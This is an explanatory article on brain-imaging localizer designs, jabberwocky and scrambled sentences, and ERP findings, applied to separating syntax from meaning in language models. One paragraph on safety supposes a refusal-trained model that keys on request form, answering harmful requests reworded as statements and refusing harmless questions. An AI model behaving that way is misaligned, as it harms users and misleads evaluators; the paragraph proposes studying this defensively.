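# Using brain-imaging localizer designs to separate syntax from meaning in language models

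## Syntax, meaning and the logic of a localizer

A localizer is a short, standard comparison of two conditions. Neuroscientists use it to find the brain areas that respond more to one condition than to the other, and then run other tests on those areas. For language, the usual comparison is between ordinary sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords. The sentences produce a stronger response in a group of frontal and temporal areas called the language network, which is on the left side in most people. Researchers have also applied the method to language models, the AI systems that write text by predicting one word or word piece after another. There, the comparison picks out numbers in the model's internal activity instead of patches of cortex. Researchers mainly want to know whether grammar and meaning depend on different parts of a model, and whether a model sometimes responds to the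 form of a request when it should respond to the meaning.

### Syntax, word meaning and sentence meaning

Linguists separate grammar from meaning with sentences that have one without the other. The best known is Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from the 1950s. English speakers accept its grammar at once but can make little sense of it, because the meanings of its words don't combine. Reversing the words, to "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", removes the grammar too. Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" keeps the grammar but removes most of the word meanings. In "the slithy toves did gyre and gimble in the wabe", the nouns, verbs and adjective are invented, yet a reader can tell that there was more than one tove, that the toves were slithy and that they gyred.

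*Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, by Shain, Kean and colleagues, gives definitions that fit both cases. Syntax covers the grammatical properties that govern the form and order of words. For example, "the cat" is a phrase, it can be the subject of "sleeps", and the -s marks this subject as singular. Word meaning, or lexical semantics, is what a speaker has learned about the concept behind a word and how people use it. Sentence meaning, or combinatorial semantics, is what the words convey together but not singly, such as that the cat is the one who sleeps. Shain and colleagues pair "There are octopuses inside the bathtub!" with "There are blickets inside the dax!" Both sentences mean that some countable things are inside a container, but only the first lets a reader guess that the container has water in it. Grammar alone therefore carries some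 meaning, which no choice of nonwords can completely remove.

### Four conditions

A string can be a sentence or a list, and it can be made of real words or nonwords. *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010) crossed these two choices to get four conditions. Volunteers read strings from each condition in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The examples come from the paper's second experiment.

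| Condition | Example | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The dog chased the cat all day long | Syntax, word meaning and sentence meaning | Nothing |
| Word list | Becky stop he the leaves bed live Maxime's | Word meaning | Most syntax, most sentence meaning |
| Jabberwocky sentence | The gou twuped the vag all lus rall | Syntax | Word meaning, most sentence meaning |
| Nonword list | Boker desh he the driles ler cice fristy's | Sound patterns, a few function words | Nearly all syntax and meaning |

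The jabberwocky example replaces the content words in the dog sentence (its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with nonwords. It keeps the function words, such as "the", along with the grammatical endings and the word order. Fedorenko and colleagues made the lists by scrambling words across sentences, including function words. If they had left the function words out, an area that only responds to words like "the" would have seemed to respond to sentence structure.

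Each condition weakens syntax or meaning without removing it completely. A word list may still contain a phrase such as "the leaves", and the nonword "driles" looks like a plural. A reader of "the blay florped the plonty mogg" can work out who did something to whom. Comparisons between conditions will therefore tend to understate what syntax or meaning contributes.

The design also leaves open whether it matters that a sentence makes sense as a whole. To test this, Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, added a condition with Chomsky-style sentences that were nonsensical but grammatical. They took 192 sentences and replaced every content word with one of the same grammatical type from the same pool, which preserved the vocabulary and grammar.

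### A worked example

Suppose that an area responds to sentences with a strength of 10, to word lists with 7, to jabberwocky sentences with 5 and to nonword lists with 3. (These are invented numbers.) Researchers work with contrasts, meaning differences in response between two conditions that they have chosen to differ in one respect:

- Structure without word meaning: jabberwocky sentences minus nonword lists, 5 − 3 = 2.
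- Word meaning without structure: word lists minus nonword lists, 7 − 3 = 4.

If the two effects were purely additive, the response to sentences would be 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, but it is 10. The extra 1 is the interaction. It also equals (10 − 7) − (5 − 3), because structure adds 3 to the response when the words are real and only 2 when they are not.

Sentence meaning should show up in that extra 1, because only the real sentences have it in full. But an interaction could also arise because familiar words make the grammar easier to follow, which may strengthen the response to syntax itself in real sentences. The interaction also depends on the scale. Structure raises the response by 43 percent with real words (from 7 to 10) and by 67 percent with nonwords (from 3 to 5), so an analyst comparing ratios would find an interaction in the opposite direction.

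The localizer's contrast, sentences minus nonword lists, is 10 − 3 = 7, which combines 2 for structure, 4 for word meaning and 1 for their interaction. An area that responds only to structure, with responses of 10, 3, 10 and 3, would also score 7. The localizer therefore finds areas that respond to language but does not show why they respond. Fedorenko and colleagues chose it anyway because narrower contrasts, such as jabberwocky sentences minus nonword lists, gave weak and variable maps in individual people.

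A reviewer of Shain and colleagues worried that such a broad contrast favours areas that mix syntax with meaning. Shain and colleagues replied that the localizer would still catch a purely syntactic area, because it would respond far more to sentences than to nonword lists. That seems right for a localizer with a fixed threshold, but it is less reassuring when researchers keep only the top scorers. Kauf and colleagues, for example, take the 10 percent of locations with the strongest contrast in each region. Locations that respond to several aspects of a sentence could then outrank those that respond to only one.

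### The subtraction assumption

*Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) traces the subtraction method to the nineteenth-century scientist Franciscus Donders, who compared how fast people react to a signal with how fast they react when they must also make a choice. He took the difference to be the time the choice required. This inference works only if adding a process leaves the others unchanged, an assumption known as pure insertion.

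*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) rejects the assumption for the brain and supports this with an experiment on naming objects. Areas low in the temporal lobe respond when people recognize an object. Retrieving the sound of a name does not activate these areas by itself, but it strongly changes their response to objects. Anyone who studied name retrieval alone would conclude that these areas play no part in it. A design that includes every combination of the two processes shows this interaction, which is the main reason to run all four language conditions instead of two.

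The assumption can fail for jabberwocky sentences. A reader who sees "twuped" may search for a real word that resembles it, which "chased" doesn't require. Another reader may give up on the grammar after a few strings. In both cases, the response to jabberwocky doesn't measure the syntactic processing that happens in normal reading.

Sentences might also produce a stronger response because they are more interesting than nonwords and so hold more attention. To address this, Fedorenko and colleagues added a memory test to their second experiment, in which volunteers decided after each string whether a given word or nonword had appeared in it. Accuracy was 98.4 percent for sentences and 85.5 percent for nonword lists, so the lists now demanded more effort. The language areas still responded more to the sentences.

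### One brain at a time, and on fresh data

The exact location of language areas varies between people. Fedorenko and colleagues divided each brain into voxels, small blocks three to four millimetres on a side, and marked those that responded significantly more to sentences than to nonword lists. No voxel passed this test in more than 18 of the 25 people. Averaging across people at a fixed location therefore mixes language tissue from some with neighbouring tissue from others, which can hide a real specialization.

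They solved this by overlaying the 25 maps, drawing broad territories where the maps tended to agree, and then selecting, for each person, the voxels that responded inside each territory. A scan with only the two localizer conditions takes 15 to 20 minutes. Each person's map was stable but differed from other people's. The pattern of the contrast across voxels correlated at 0.52 on average between two halves of one person's data, compared with 0.10 between different people.

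The same caution applies even more to language models. If two copies of a model start training from different random numbers, there is no reason to expect the 500th unit in a layer of one copy to do the same job as the 500th unit in the other, so researchers have to run the localizer separately in each model.

Researchers also have to test the units a localizer selects on data that weren't used to select them. Among 10,000 units that respond to nothing, any difference between conditions is noise, but the 100 with the largest difference will show an average difference of about 2.7 standard deviations on the data used to select them and about zero on new data. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls this reuse of data "double dipping" and warns against it. Double dipping can also distort comparisons that seem to have little to do with the selection. In a simulation from the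 MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, conditions A and B had identical true effects. When the same data were used to select a region by its difference between A and another condition, D, and to measure its response, A and B came out significantly different. The distortion disappeared with independent data. Fedorenko and colleagues guarded against it by leaving each person's first scanning run out of the selection and measuring responses in that run.

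A language model has no scanner noise, and with its weights fixed, it produces essentially the same activity each time it processes the same sentence. Chance can still affect which units the localizer selects, through the choice of sentences. If the localizer's sentences happen to mention animals more often than a fair sample would, it may select units that respond to animals, and only testing with new sentences will reveal this.

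### Response and causal role

An area is selective for language if it responds to language and little to anything else. The localizer alone can't show this, because it compares only sentences and nonwords. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) used the standard contrast to find each volunteer's language areas, then had the volunteers read short programs and prose versions of the same problems. The language areas responded strongly to the prose and weakly to code in Python, a text-based programming language. They responded no more to code in ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for children, than to nonwords.

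A strong response still does not show that a task needs the area. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether drawings showed plausible events, such as a cop arresting a criminal, or implausible ones, such as a criminal arresting a cop. In healthy volunteers, the language areas responded during this task, though less than they did to sentences. Yet two men with massive damage to those areas did nearly as well as people of their age without damage, while failing badly at matching sentences to the same pictures. The study had only these two patients, and their conditions had begun 14 and 22 years earlier, so other tissue could have taken over some of the damaged areas' functions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a task needs every area that responds during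 it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If an area is equally involved in processing sentences and nonword lists, its response cancels out in the subtraction and the localizer misses it.

The two patients may have lost one ability and kept another because matching sentences to pictures is harder, so any damage would impair it first. A double dissociation rules this out. Damage to A impairs function 1 and spares function 2, while damage to B does the reverse, and no single ranking of difficulty can produce both results. A double dissociation between syntax and meaning in a language model would require one set of units whose loss makes the model accept "the dogs barks" while it still associates dogs with barking, and another set whose loss removes that association while the model's verbs still agree with their subjects.

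### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes an output from a token's vector and information from the tokens before it, then adds that output to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

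A unit is one number in this internal activity at a given layer; many researchers call it a neuron. To run a localizer, a researcher feeds the model sentences and nonword lists, records every unit's activity, and keeps the units whose activity differs most between the two. One problem specific to models is that a jabberwocky sentence can contain more tokens than the sentence it copies, because "chased" may be a single token while "twuped" breaks into several.

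Ablation means switching off a unit, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. Researchers can also ablate a direction, which is a fixed combination of many units. The average is often safer because a unit may never be zero in ordinary use. Setting it to zero may then make the model fail because its activity has become abnormal, regardless of what the unit normally does. A fair test also ablates an equal number of randomly chosen units for comparison, since any sufficiently large loss will do some harm. Neurologists can't choose where strokes and infections cause damage, but researchers can ablate any unit in a model and restore it after the test.

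This matters for safety because a model that responds to the form of a request can fail when the form changes but the meaning does not. If a model trained to refuse harmful requests relies partly on sentence form, such as a question opening with "How do I", it may answer a harmful request phrased as a statement and refuse a harmless question with that opening. The model would look safe in any test that used only the usual wording for harmful requests. Comparing requests that share a meaning but differ in form could identify the units that respond to form, and ablating those units would show whether refusal depends on them.

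## Brain imaging with real and nonsense sentences

### The localizer in current use

The standard language localizer takes about twelve minutes. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran it on 772 people in *The Extended Language Network*. Each six-second trial starts with a blank screen for 100 milliseconds. A 12-word sentence or a list of 12 nonwords then appears one item at a time, for 450 milliseconds each. Next, a drawing of a hand appears for 400 milliseconds and the volunteer presses a button, a task meant only to keep people awake. The trial ends with another 100 milliseconds of blank screen. Three trials of the same kind form a block. A run has eight blocks of sentences, eight of nonword lists and five 14-second rests, and lasts 358 seconds. Two runs give 48 sentences and 48 nonword lists per person. The 2010 original was much longer because it had all four conditions and usually eight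 runs.

In the original study, Fedorenko and colleagues also had to decide which patches of responding tissue count as the same area in different people. They overlaid the maps of 25 volunteers and ran an algorithm that started from each local peak of overlap and added neighbouring voxels until it reached another peak's territory. This gave 180 territories, most of them tiny and found in only a few people. Sixteen contained responding voxels in at least 20 of the 25 volunteers. The researchers kept thirteen of these after checking whether they responded more strongly to sentences in data left out of the selection, in 12 new people, and when those people listened instead of reading. Three of the thirteen narrowly missed one of the criteria. The listening test matters because an area that responded only to print might be processing letters.

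Later studies reuse existing territories. Shain and colleagues used six in the left hemisphere, drawn from the maps of 220 other people. Within each territory, they kept the 10 percent of each volunteer's voxels with the highest t-values for sentences minus nonword lists (the difference divided by its statistical uncertainty). The selected areas were therefore the same size in every volunteer, but in slightly different places. This rule would select voxels even in a brain with no preference for sentences, so they chose the voxels using one run and confirmed the preference in the other before turning to their main experiment.

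### Jabberwocky falls in between

Jabberwocky sentences activate the language network less than real sentences do, but more than nonword lists do. In the 2010 data, 12 of the 13 areas responded significantly more to jabberwocky sentences than to nonword lists, and 10 of the 13 responded significantly more to real sentences than to jabberwocky. The response to word lists also fell in between, and it differed significantly from the response to jabberwocky in only one area. Shain and colleagues later found the same order with new participants and materials.

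We would expect this if each area contributes to both structure and word meaning. The orbital part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, low in the frontal lobe, fitted less well because it showed a significant effect of structure but no significant overall effect of word meaning. An area for syntax alone should behave roughly this way, and a French experiment soon pointed to the same place.

### Evidence for areas tuned to structure

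*Cortical representation of the constituent structure of sentences* (Pallier, Devauchelle and Dehaene, 2011) varied how much structure a text contained instead of comparing only sentences with lists. Each text was 12 words long and in French. The texts ranged from 12 unrelated words, through strings of unconnected phrases of two, three, four or six words, to a single sentence comparable to "I believe that you should accept the proposal of your new associate". Twenty people read real words, and another twenty read jabberwocky versions.

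The researchers reasoned that the brain has to hold a growing structure as a phrase unfolds. In their simplest model, activity rises by one unit with every word that fits the current phrase and drops back when a word doesn't fit. If each phrase starts at one, average activity over a phrase of n words is (n + 1)/2. This gives 1 for unrelated words, 2.5 for four-word phrases and 6.5 for a twelve-word sentence. With real words, a longer phrase also makes the next word easier to predict, so a changing response could reflect prediction. The jabberwocky group controlled for this because nonwords are almost impossible to predict at any phrase length.

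With real words, activity rose with phrase length in six areas of the left frontal and temporal lobes. In most of them, the rise was closer to logarithmic than linear, so going from one word to two added about as much activity as going from six to twelve. Activity also came later for longer phrases, by 1.4 seconds in the front part of the superior temporal sulcus (a long groove in the temporal lobe), which fits a gradual build-up.

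The areas seemed to differ in how they responded to jabberwocky. The temporal pole, the front of the superior temporal sulcus and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes responded to phrase length significantly less with jabberwocky than with real words. Two inferior frontal areas and the back of the superior temporal sulcus showed no significant difference between the jabberwocky and real-word groups. Pallier and colleagues concluded that these last three areas extract abstract sentence frames without using word meaning, while the others encode units of meaning.

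The evidence for the frame-building areas was weaker than this summary suggests. At the strict statistical threshold that the researchers used for real words, the jabberwocky group showed a phrase-length effect in only one area, the orbital part of the inferior frontal gyrus. The other two areas showed the effect only at a looser threshold. The claim that meaning made no difference rested on the failure to detect a difference between two separate groups of people.

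Other work supports a special role for structure in some of these areas. Ohta, Fukui and Sakai (2013), in *Syntactic Computation in the Human Brain*, used jabberwocky sentences to test whether activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus follows the "Degree of Merger", which measures how deeply phrases nest inside one another. *Computational principles of syntax in the regions specialized for language* reports that this measure and a count of the searches needed to link parts of the sentence were together enough to explain the differences in brain response between nested, simple and conjoined sentences. This is good evidence that structure matters even without familiar words, but sentences without real content words can't show that an area ignores word meaning.

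Goucha and Friederici (2015) also reported a split between syntax and meaning, in a brain layout similar to the one Pallier and colleagues found. Matchin and Hickok (2020) proposed a model in which the posterior temporal lobe has the leading role. In this model, it receives words from perceptual areas, identifies their grammatical categories and how they group into phrases, and passes the result to conceptual areas. An area could do this and still respond more to real words than to nonwords, so the model doesn't require an area that responds equally to both.

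### The same conditions in the same people

Shain and colleagues repeated the phrase-length experiment in English and changed the design to remove its main weaknesses. Each volunteer read both real and jabberwocky text, and the researchers used the separate localizer to find each person's language areas. Pallier and colleagues had used the same locations for everyone, and had used the same data to choose those regions and to measure responses in them.

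The first experiment, with 15 people, used only real words, and the response rose with phrase length in every area. The second had 40 people, as many as the French study, and added jabberwocky. Across the network, the response grew by 0.18 percentage points of signal for each step up in phrase length with real words, and by 0.11 with jabberwocky. Both effects were significant, replicating the central finding of the French study. *Commonalities and Asymmetries in the Neurobiological Infrastructure for Language Production and Comprehension*, from a different research group, also reports that activity in and around the language network increases with phrase length, both when people speak and when they listen.

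The evidence for the division of labour was weaker. An area that handles only syntax should respond equally to real words and jabberwocky, and its response should rise equally fast with phrase length in both. The two columns below show how much the real-word and jabberwocky results differed on these measures in the second experiment, in percentage points of signal change, so a syntax-only area should score zero in both columns.

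| Area in the left hemisphere | Response to real words minus response to jabberwocky | Extra rise per step in phrase length when the words are real |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior frontal, orbital part | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Inferior frontal | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Middle frontal | 0.91 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Anterior temporal | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Posterior temporal | 0.94 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Angular gyrus | 0.49 | 0.09 |

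Every area responded significantly more to real words. The anterior temporal area, which the French study had assigned to meaning, also responded to phrase length in jabberwocky. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020) had already argued against a separate area for syntax in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings throughout the language network*.

Part of the disagreement comes from the method of analysis. When Shain and colleagues selected each person's most responsive voxels inside the French study's regions, the jabberwocky effect was 0.08 per step. When they averaged over each whole region, as Pallier and colleagues had done, the effect fell to 0.02 and was significant only at the back of the superior temporal sulcus. The preference for real words in the inferior frontal regions was also no longer significant. Averaging over fixed regions can therefore produce much of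 the French pattern even when analyzing the same brains individually does not. But it doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because even in this analysis the response of the inferior frontal regions rose faster with phrase length when the words were real, which contradicts the claim that these regions build structure regardless of meaning.

One good defense of syntactic areas is that jabberwocky may be harder to parse than real text. If readers recover less structure from it, an area that handles only syntax would respond less to it, and its response would rise more slowly with phrase length. Shain and colleagues raise part of this objection themselves. They answer that their jabberwocky contained enough recoverable structure to raise the response throughout most of the network, and to raise it as steeply as real text did in the posterior temporal area.

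In the 2010 data, 12 of the 13 areas responded significantly more to word lists than to nonword lists, although neither contains much to parse. This is solid evidence against an area that responds only to abstract sentence frames. It is weaker evidence against an area that handles syntax more broadly, because many theories of grammar hold that people store most syntactic information with individual words. Anyone who knows the word "give", for example, also knows that it takes a giver, a gift and a recipient. Replacing it with a nonword removes that grammatical information along with the meaning.

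The two studies also differ on why longer phrases produce a stronger response. Pallier and colleagues found weaker responses to strings that cut across phrase boundaries, such as "new car are very", than to complete phrases of the same length, and took this as a sign that the areas build phrases. In their third experiment, Shain and colleagues gave 20 people stretches of text, 86.5 percent of which were not complete phrases. The response rose by 0.19 per step, the same as in their first experiment. This suggests that the response depends on the amount of connected text, whether or not it ends where a phrase ends. Predictability doesn't explain the rise, because words in the longer stretches were easier to predict on average, and the language network usually responds more to words that are hard to predict.

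### The posterior temporal exception

The posterior temporal area is the best remaining candidate for a special role in syntax. Its response rose almost equally fast with real words and with jabberwocky, and the two slopes differed significantly less there than in either inferior frontal area. This result fits Matchin and Hickok's proposal fairly well but is hard to reconcile with the older view that syntax is processed in Broca's area, in the inferior frontal lobe. Fedorenko (2025) adds in *Neuroscience of Syntax* that damage to the posterior temporal area causes longer-lasting language problems than damage elsewhere in the network, and calls for more work on whether the area has a privileged role.

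Yet the same area had the largest preference for real words of the six, so its response depends on vocabulary. It may identify words and their grammatical relations while other areas process the combined meaning. The evidence that it does not respond to sentence meaning is also imprecise. The extra rise with real words was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.02, so values up to about 0.06 are compatible with the data. That range includes 0.05, the size of the anterior temporal area's effect, which was significant.

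The angular gyrus responded to phrase length only when the words were real, as Pallier and colleagues had found for the nearby junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. This suggests that the angular gyrus processes meaning, but it may not be a language area, because it responds to pictures and videos of events at least as strongly as to sentences, and its activity correlates only weakly with that of the language areas. Shain and colleagues have begun to leave it out of the language network.

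### Scrambled, backward and nonsensical sentences

Another way to separate structure from meaning is to keep the real words but change their order. In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) scanned 47 people as they read 12-word sentences with one, three, five or seven random swaps of neighbouring words. Three swaps can turn "the dog chased the cat" into "dog the cat chased the". After seven swaps, the longest stretch that was still grammatical and meaningful averaged about 4.5 words, down from 12.

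The swaps ruined the grammar but left words that belong together close to each other. To measure this, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of the two words, and P(a, b) is the probability of finding them together. If "tasty" and "apple" each have a probability of one in a thousand, they would appear together by chance once in a million pairs. If they actually appear together 20 times in a million, their PMI is log 20, or about 3. Mollica and colleagues averaged the positive PMI values for all pairs within a sliding window of four words, and found that seven swaps left the average close to that of intact sentences.

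The language areas responded as strongly to sentences with swapped words as to intact ones. The response fell only when the researchers moved related words far apart, and then it dropped to the level produced by a word list. They concluded that the main function of these areas is to combine words into larger meanings, and that they can do so even when the word order is ungrammatical.

Another explanation is that readers silently repair the sentence and then parse it as usual. Kauf and colleagues tested this by presenting sentences with their words in reverse order. Reversal leaves every word with the same neighbours, so it preserves local associations, but it should make the original structure hard to recover while reading. If the network needs only words that go together, backward sentences should produce a full response, but the response was relatively low.

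To check that people can repair the swapped sentences, the researchers ran a separate online experiment. Words appeared one at a time, and after each new word participants could drag the words into a more likely order. They managed to reconstruct the locally swapped sentences as they went along, but had much more trouble with heavily rearranged ones, including backward sentences. This supports the repair explanation, but only indirectly, because the scanned participants did not do this task. The analysis also kept only 72 of 140 participants, after excluding those who did poorly on practice-like items, so it may overstate how easily an average reader repairs a sentence. English also relies heavily on word order, so backward sentences might be less disruptive in a language that marks who did what with word endings.

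Kauf and colleagues found that nonsensical but grammatical sentences produced a response similar in size to that of ordinary sentences. These sentences don't describe plausible events either, so implausibility is unlikely to explain the weaker response to jabberwocky. Jabberwocky lacks real words, along with the concepts and grammatical information they carry. Kauf and colleagues conclude that being able to build a syntactic structure while reading is both necessary and sufficient for a full response. "Sufficient" seems too strong if one counts jabberwocky, because readers can at least partly build its structure and still show a weaker response. The claim works better for strings of real words.

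Evelina Fedorenko is the senior author of both scrambling studies, so her laboratory revised its own account when it changed the explanation from word combination to parsing. She also co-wrote the 2010 study, the English phrase-length study and the 2026 survey of 772 people. Several groups have found support for the phrase-length effect, but the case presented here against any syntax-only area relies heavily on one laboratory's methods.

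### What voxels can hide

Even if no area handles syntax alone, some neurons might. A voxel two millimetres on a side contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and researchers usually blur the images slightly and then average over many voxels. Suppose that half the neurons in a voxel respond only to structure and the other half only to word meaning (the numbers are invented):

| | Sentences | Word lists | Jabberwocky sentences | Nonword lists |
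|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-only neurons | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Meaning-only neurons | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the voxel | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The bottom row has the order that brain-imaging studies repeatedly find. A voxel in which every neuron responds equally to structure and meaning would produce the same row, so the usual four-condition result can't show whether individual neurons separate the two completely or mix them completely. Shain and colleagues found a steeper rise with real words, which rules out a voxel with only one group of neurons for structure and another for meaning, because adding the two groups' responses can't produce an interaction. But a third group that responds only when structure and word meaning occur together could produce one.

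All six areas of the network responded more strongly to real words, and it would take a flaw in the materials to overturn the resulting conclusion that none of them is purely syntactic. Claims that an area is insensitive to something are less secure, because more data can reveal an effect that earlier tests missed. For example, the orbital inferior frontal area showed no significant overall effect of word meaning in 2010, when the test used one run from each of 25 people. With 40 people and ten short runs each, the difference there between real words and jabberwocky was 0.67 percentage points and highly significant.

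The result also covers only the areas that researchers tested. Wolna and colleagues identified 17 further areas outside the core network that respond to both written and spoken language, including parts of the hippocampus and cerebellum. Most respond more to language than to a demanding nonverbal memory task. What each area contributes to language is still unknown.

Finally, these studies compare the average strength of an area's response, but two kinds of information can raise that average equally while producing different patterns of activity within the area. Fedorenko accepts that small populations of neurons, single cells or rhythms across the network could be selective for syntax, but reports that nobody has yet found such selectivity in any of them. Electrodes inside the skull record from much less tissue at a time, so they can measure activity in finer detail.

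## Electrical recordings of the brain during reading

The blood-oxygen signal measured by a brain scanner lags several seconds behind neural activity and blends the responses to all the words in a short sentence. Electrical recordings track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, so they can show at which word two conditions begin to differ.

Most of these studies use electrodes on the scalp. The voltage change that follows a single word is small compared with the brain's other activity, so researchers present many sentences of the same kind, line up the recordings at the moment the critical word appears, and average them. The resulting wave, called an event-related potential, shows the typical response to that kind of word. It gives precise timing but only a rough location, because each electrode picks up the summed activity of thousands or millions of neurons.

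### The N400 and the P600

In *Reading Senseless Sentences*, Kutas and Hillyard (1980) showed volunteers 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second. In two of their experiments, a random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that was grammatical but made little sense, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks". These endings produced a negative wave that began about 250 milliseconds after the word appeared and peaked at about 400, which is why researchers call it the N400. The wave was larger in the experiment with strongly absurd endings ("He took a sip from the transmitter") than in the one with milder endings ("He took a sip from the waterfall").

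The N400 is not a general response to surprise. In a third experiment, every ending made sense, but a quarter of the final words appeared in oversized letters. Those words produced a positive wave instead. When the researchers mixed odd meanings and odd letter sizes in one series, each still produced its own wave.

Kutas and Hillyard (1983), in *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies*, inserted grammatical errors and words whose meaning didn't fit the context into passages of prose. The words that didn't fit produced a large N400, while the grammatical errors produced smaller and less consistent waves with a different distribution over the scalp.

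In 1992, Osterhout and Holcomb found a clearer response to grammar, using sentences such as "The broker hoped to sell the stock was sent to jail". Replacing "hoped" with "persuaded" makes this sentence grammatical, though awkward, because it can then mean that the broker was sent to jail after somebody persuaded him to sell the stock. "Hoped" doesn't allow this reading, as the reader discovers at "was". At that word, the ungrammatical version produced a positive wave, called the P600, which started after 400 to 500 milliseconds and lasted for about 400. *A time and place for language comprehension* (Brouwer and Hoeks, 2013) gives a simpler error that also produces a P600, "The spoilt child throw". For some time, the N400 seemed to be the brain's response to problems of meaning and the P600 its response to problems of syntax.

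### Grammatical errors in jabberwocky

If the P600 reflected only syntax, a grammatical error should produce the same P600 in jabberwocky as in ordinary English. Yamada and Neville tested this. According to Usler and Weber-Fox (2015), *Neurodevelopment for syntactic processing distinguishes childhood stuttering recovery versus persistence*, errors in jabberwocky produced a strong negative wave at about 200 milliseconds, but a weaker P600 than errors in English. The early wave usually appears over the front of the head, often on the left. Many researchers attribute it to automatic parsing, partly because it stays the same whether errors are rare or common.

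Fitzroy and Sanders (2013), in *Musical Expertise Modulates Early Processing of Syntactic Violations in Language*, played some of the same sentences to 20 musicians and 20 non-musicians instead of having them read. The error was an extra function word, as in "Kara can write the letters to those her friends" or, in the jabberwocky version, "Cooly can wrog the lapples to those her floams". The researchers compared the response to "her" in these sentences and in the correct versions, so any difference had to come from the context.

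The early negative wave was about as large in jabberwocky as in English. The P600 was smaller in jabberwocky, but the reduction was only marginally significant (p = 0.057 with both groups combined), and the non-musicians alone showed no sign of it. Some earlier studies also found a smaller P600 or none in jabberwocky, while Hahne and Jescheniak reported a contrary result. The reduction is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the experiment.

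Fitzroy and Sanders suggest that listeners put less effort into repairing a sentence when it has no meaning to recover. The errors were also harder to detect in jabberwocky. Non-musicians' sensitivity to them fell from 5.1 in English to 3.2 in jabberwocky, on a scale where zero means guessing. The researchers analyzed only the sentences that people judged correctly, which excludes missed errors but not errors that people noticed late or with less confidence.

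The early wave is therefore a better candidate than the P600 for a response to syntax alone. But in both studies its distribution over the scalp differed between English and jabberwocky, so word meaning appears to influence it somewhat.

The same error can also produce different waves in different people. Usler and Weber-Fox played a story containing English and jabberwocky sentences to 31 children aged six and seven, who either stuttered, had recovered from stuttering, or had never stuttered. Grammatical errors in English produced a P600 in all groups. Errors in jabberwocky produced a P600 in the children who had recovered or had never stuttered, but a wave resembling the N400 in the 11 who still stuttered. The researchers think these 11 may have relied more on meaning to process grammar. The groups were small and differed on a test of spoken language, so this explanation is tentative.

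### Grammatical sentences that produce a P600

Experiments using sentences with correct grammar and an impossible meaning contradicted the view that the N400 reflects meaning and the P600 reflects syntax. Brouwer and Hoeks discuss a Dutch sentence that translates word for word as "The javelin has the athletes thrown". The word order is normal in Dutch, but the sentence means that the javelin threw the athletes. On that view, "thrown" should produce a larger N400 here than in "The javelin was by the athletes thrown", which makes sense. Instead, it produced a larger P600 and no difference in the N400. Kuperberg, Caplan and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of processing syntactic, semantic, and thematic relationships in sentences*, likewise found a small N400 and a robust P600 when a verb implied that an inanimate noun was performing the action.

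Brouwer and Hoeks explain these results with the retrieval-integration account, in which the N400 reflects how hard it is to retrieve a word's meaning from memory. The P600 reflects how hard it is to combine that meaning with the reader's understanding of what the writer means. Every word involves both steps. "Javelin" and "athletes" make "thrown" easy to retrieve no matter who throws whom, so the N400 doesn't change. The difficulty comes in the second step, when the reader has to make sense of a javelin that throws people. "Socks" is hard to retrieve after "warm bread", which explains the original N400.

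The account doesn't easily explain the rest of the response to "socks". Bread spread with socks makes about as little sense as a javelin throwing athletes, so "socks" should also be hard to integrate and produce a P600. But Kutas and Hillyard found no significant positive wave between 600 and 900 milliseconds in that experiment. This doesn't refute the account, because the experiment had only 12 participants and a lingering N400 could have cancelled part of a positive wave.

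Brouwer and Hoeks also propose that the left posterior middle temporal gyrus is the hub for retrieval and the left inferior frontal gyrus is the hub for integration. The posterior temporal area's strong preference for real words fits this proposal, but its response to phrase length in jabberwocky doesn't.

A rival view is that the P600 is several responses that look alike. Regel, Meyer and Gunter (2014), in *Distinguishing Neurocognitive Processes Reflected by P600 Effects*, gave 40 German students short stories that ended in a sentence such as "That is rich", which was literal after one story and ironic after another. In some versions the last word had a wrong ending, roughly like "That is richs". Both irony and the grammatical error produced a P600, but the response to the error spread widely over the scalp, while the response to irony appeared only around the centre and just behind it.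 Slower brain rhythms also differed between the two, and Regel and colleagues concluded that the processes are probably distinct. However, they had reasoned that independent processes could add up to a larger P600 when a sentence was both ironic and ungrammatical, and they did not find this increase.

Other researchers attribute the P600 to conflict between grammar and word meanings. In the javelin sentence, the word meanings suggest that the athletes did the throwing, but the grammar makes the javelin the thrower. Kim and Sikos found evidence that some grammatical cues resist this pressure from meaning better than others. Conflict plausibly explains the P600 in the javelin sentence, but less obviously in irony, where the grammar and the word meanings agree.

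Under all of these explanations, a P600 can occur without a grammatical error, so a P600 alone is not good evidence that a reader is processing syntax.

### Inserting errors or removing ingredients

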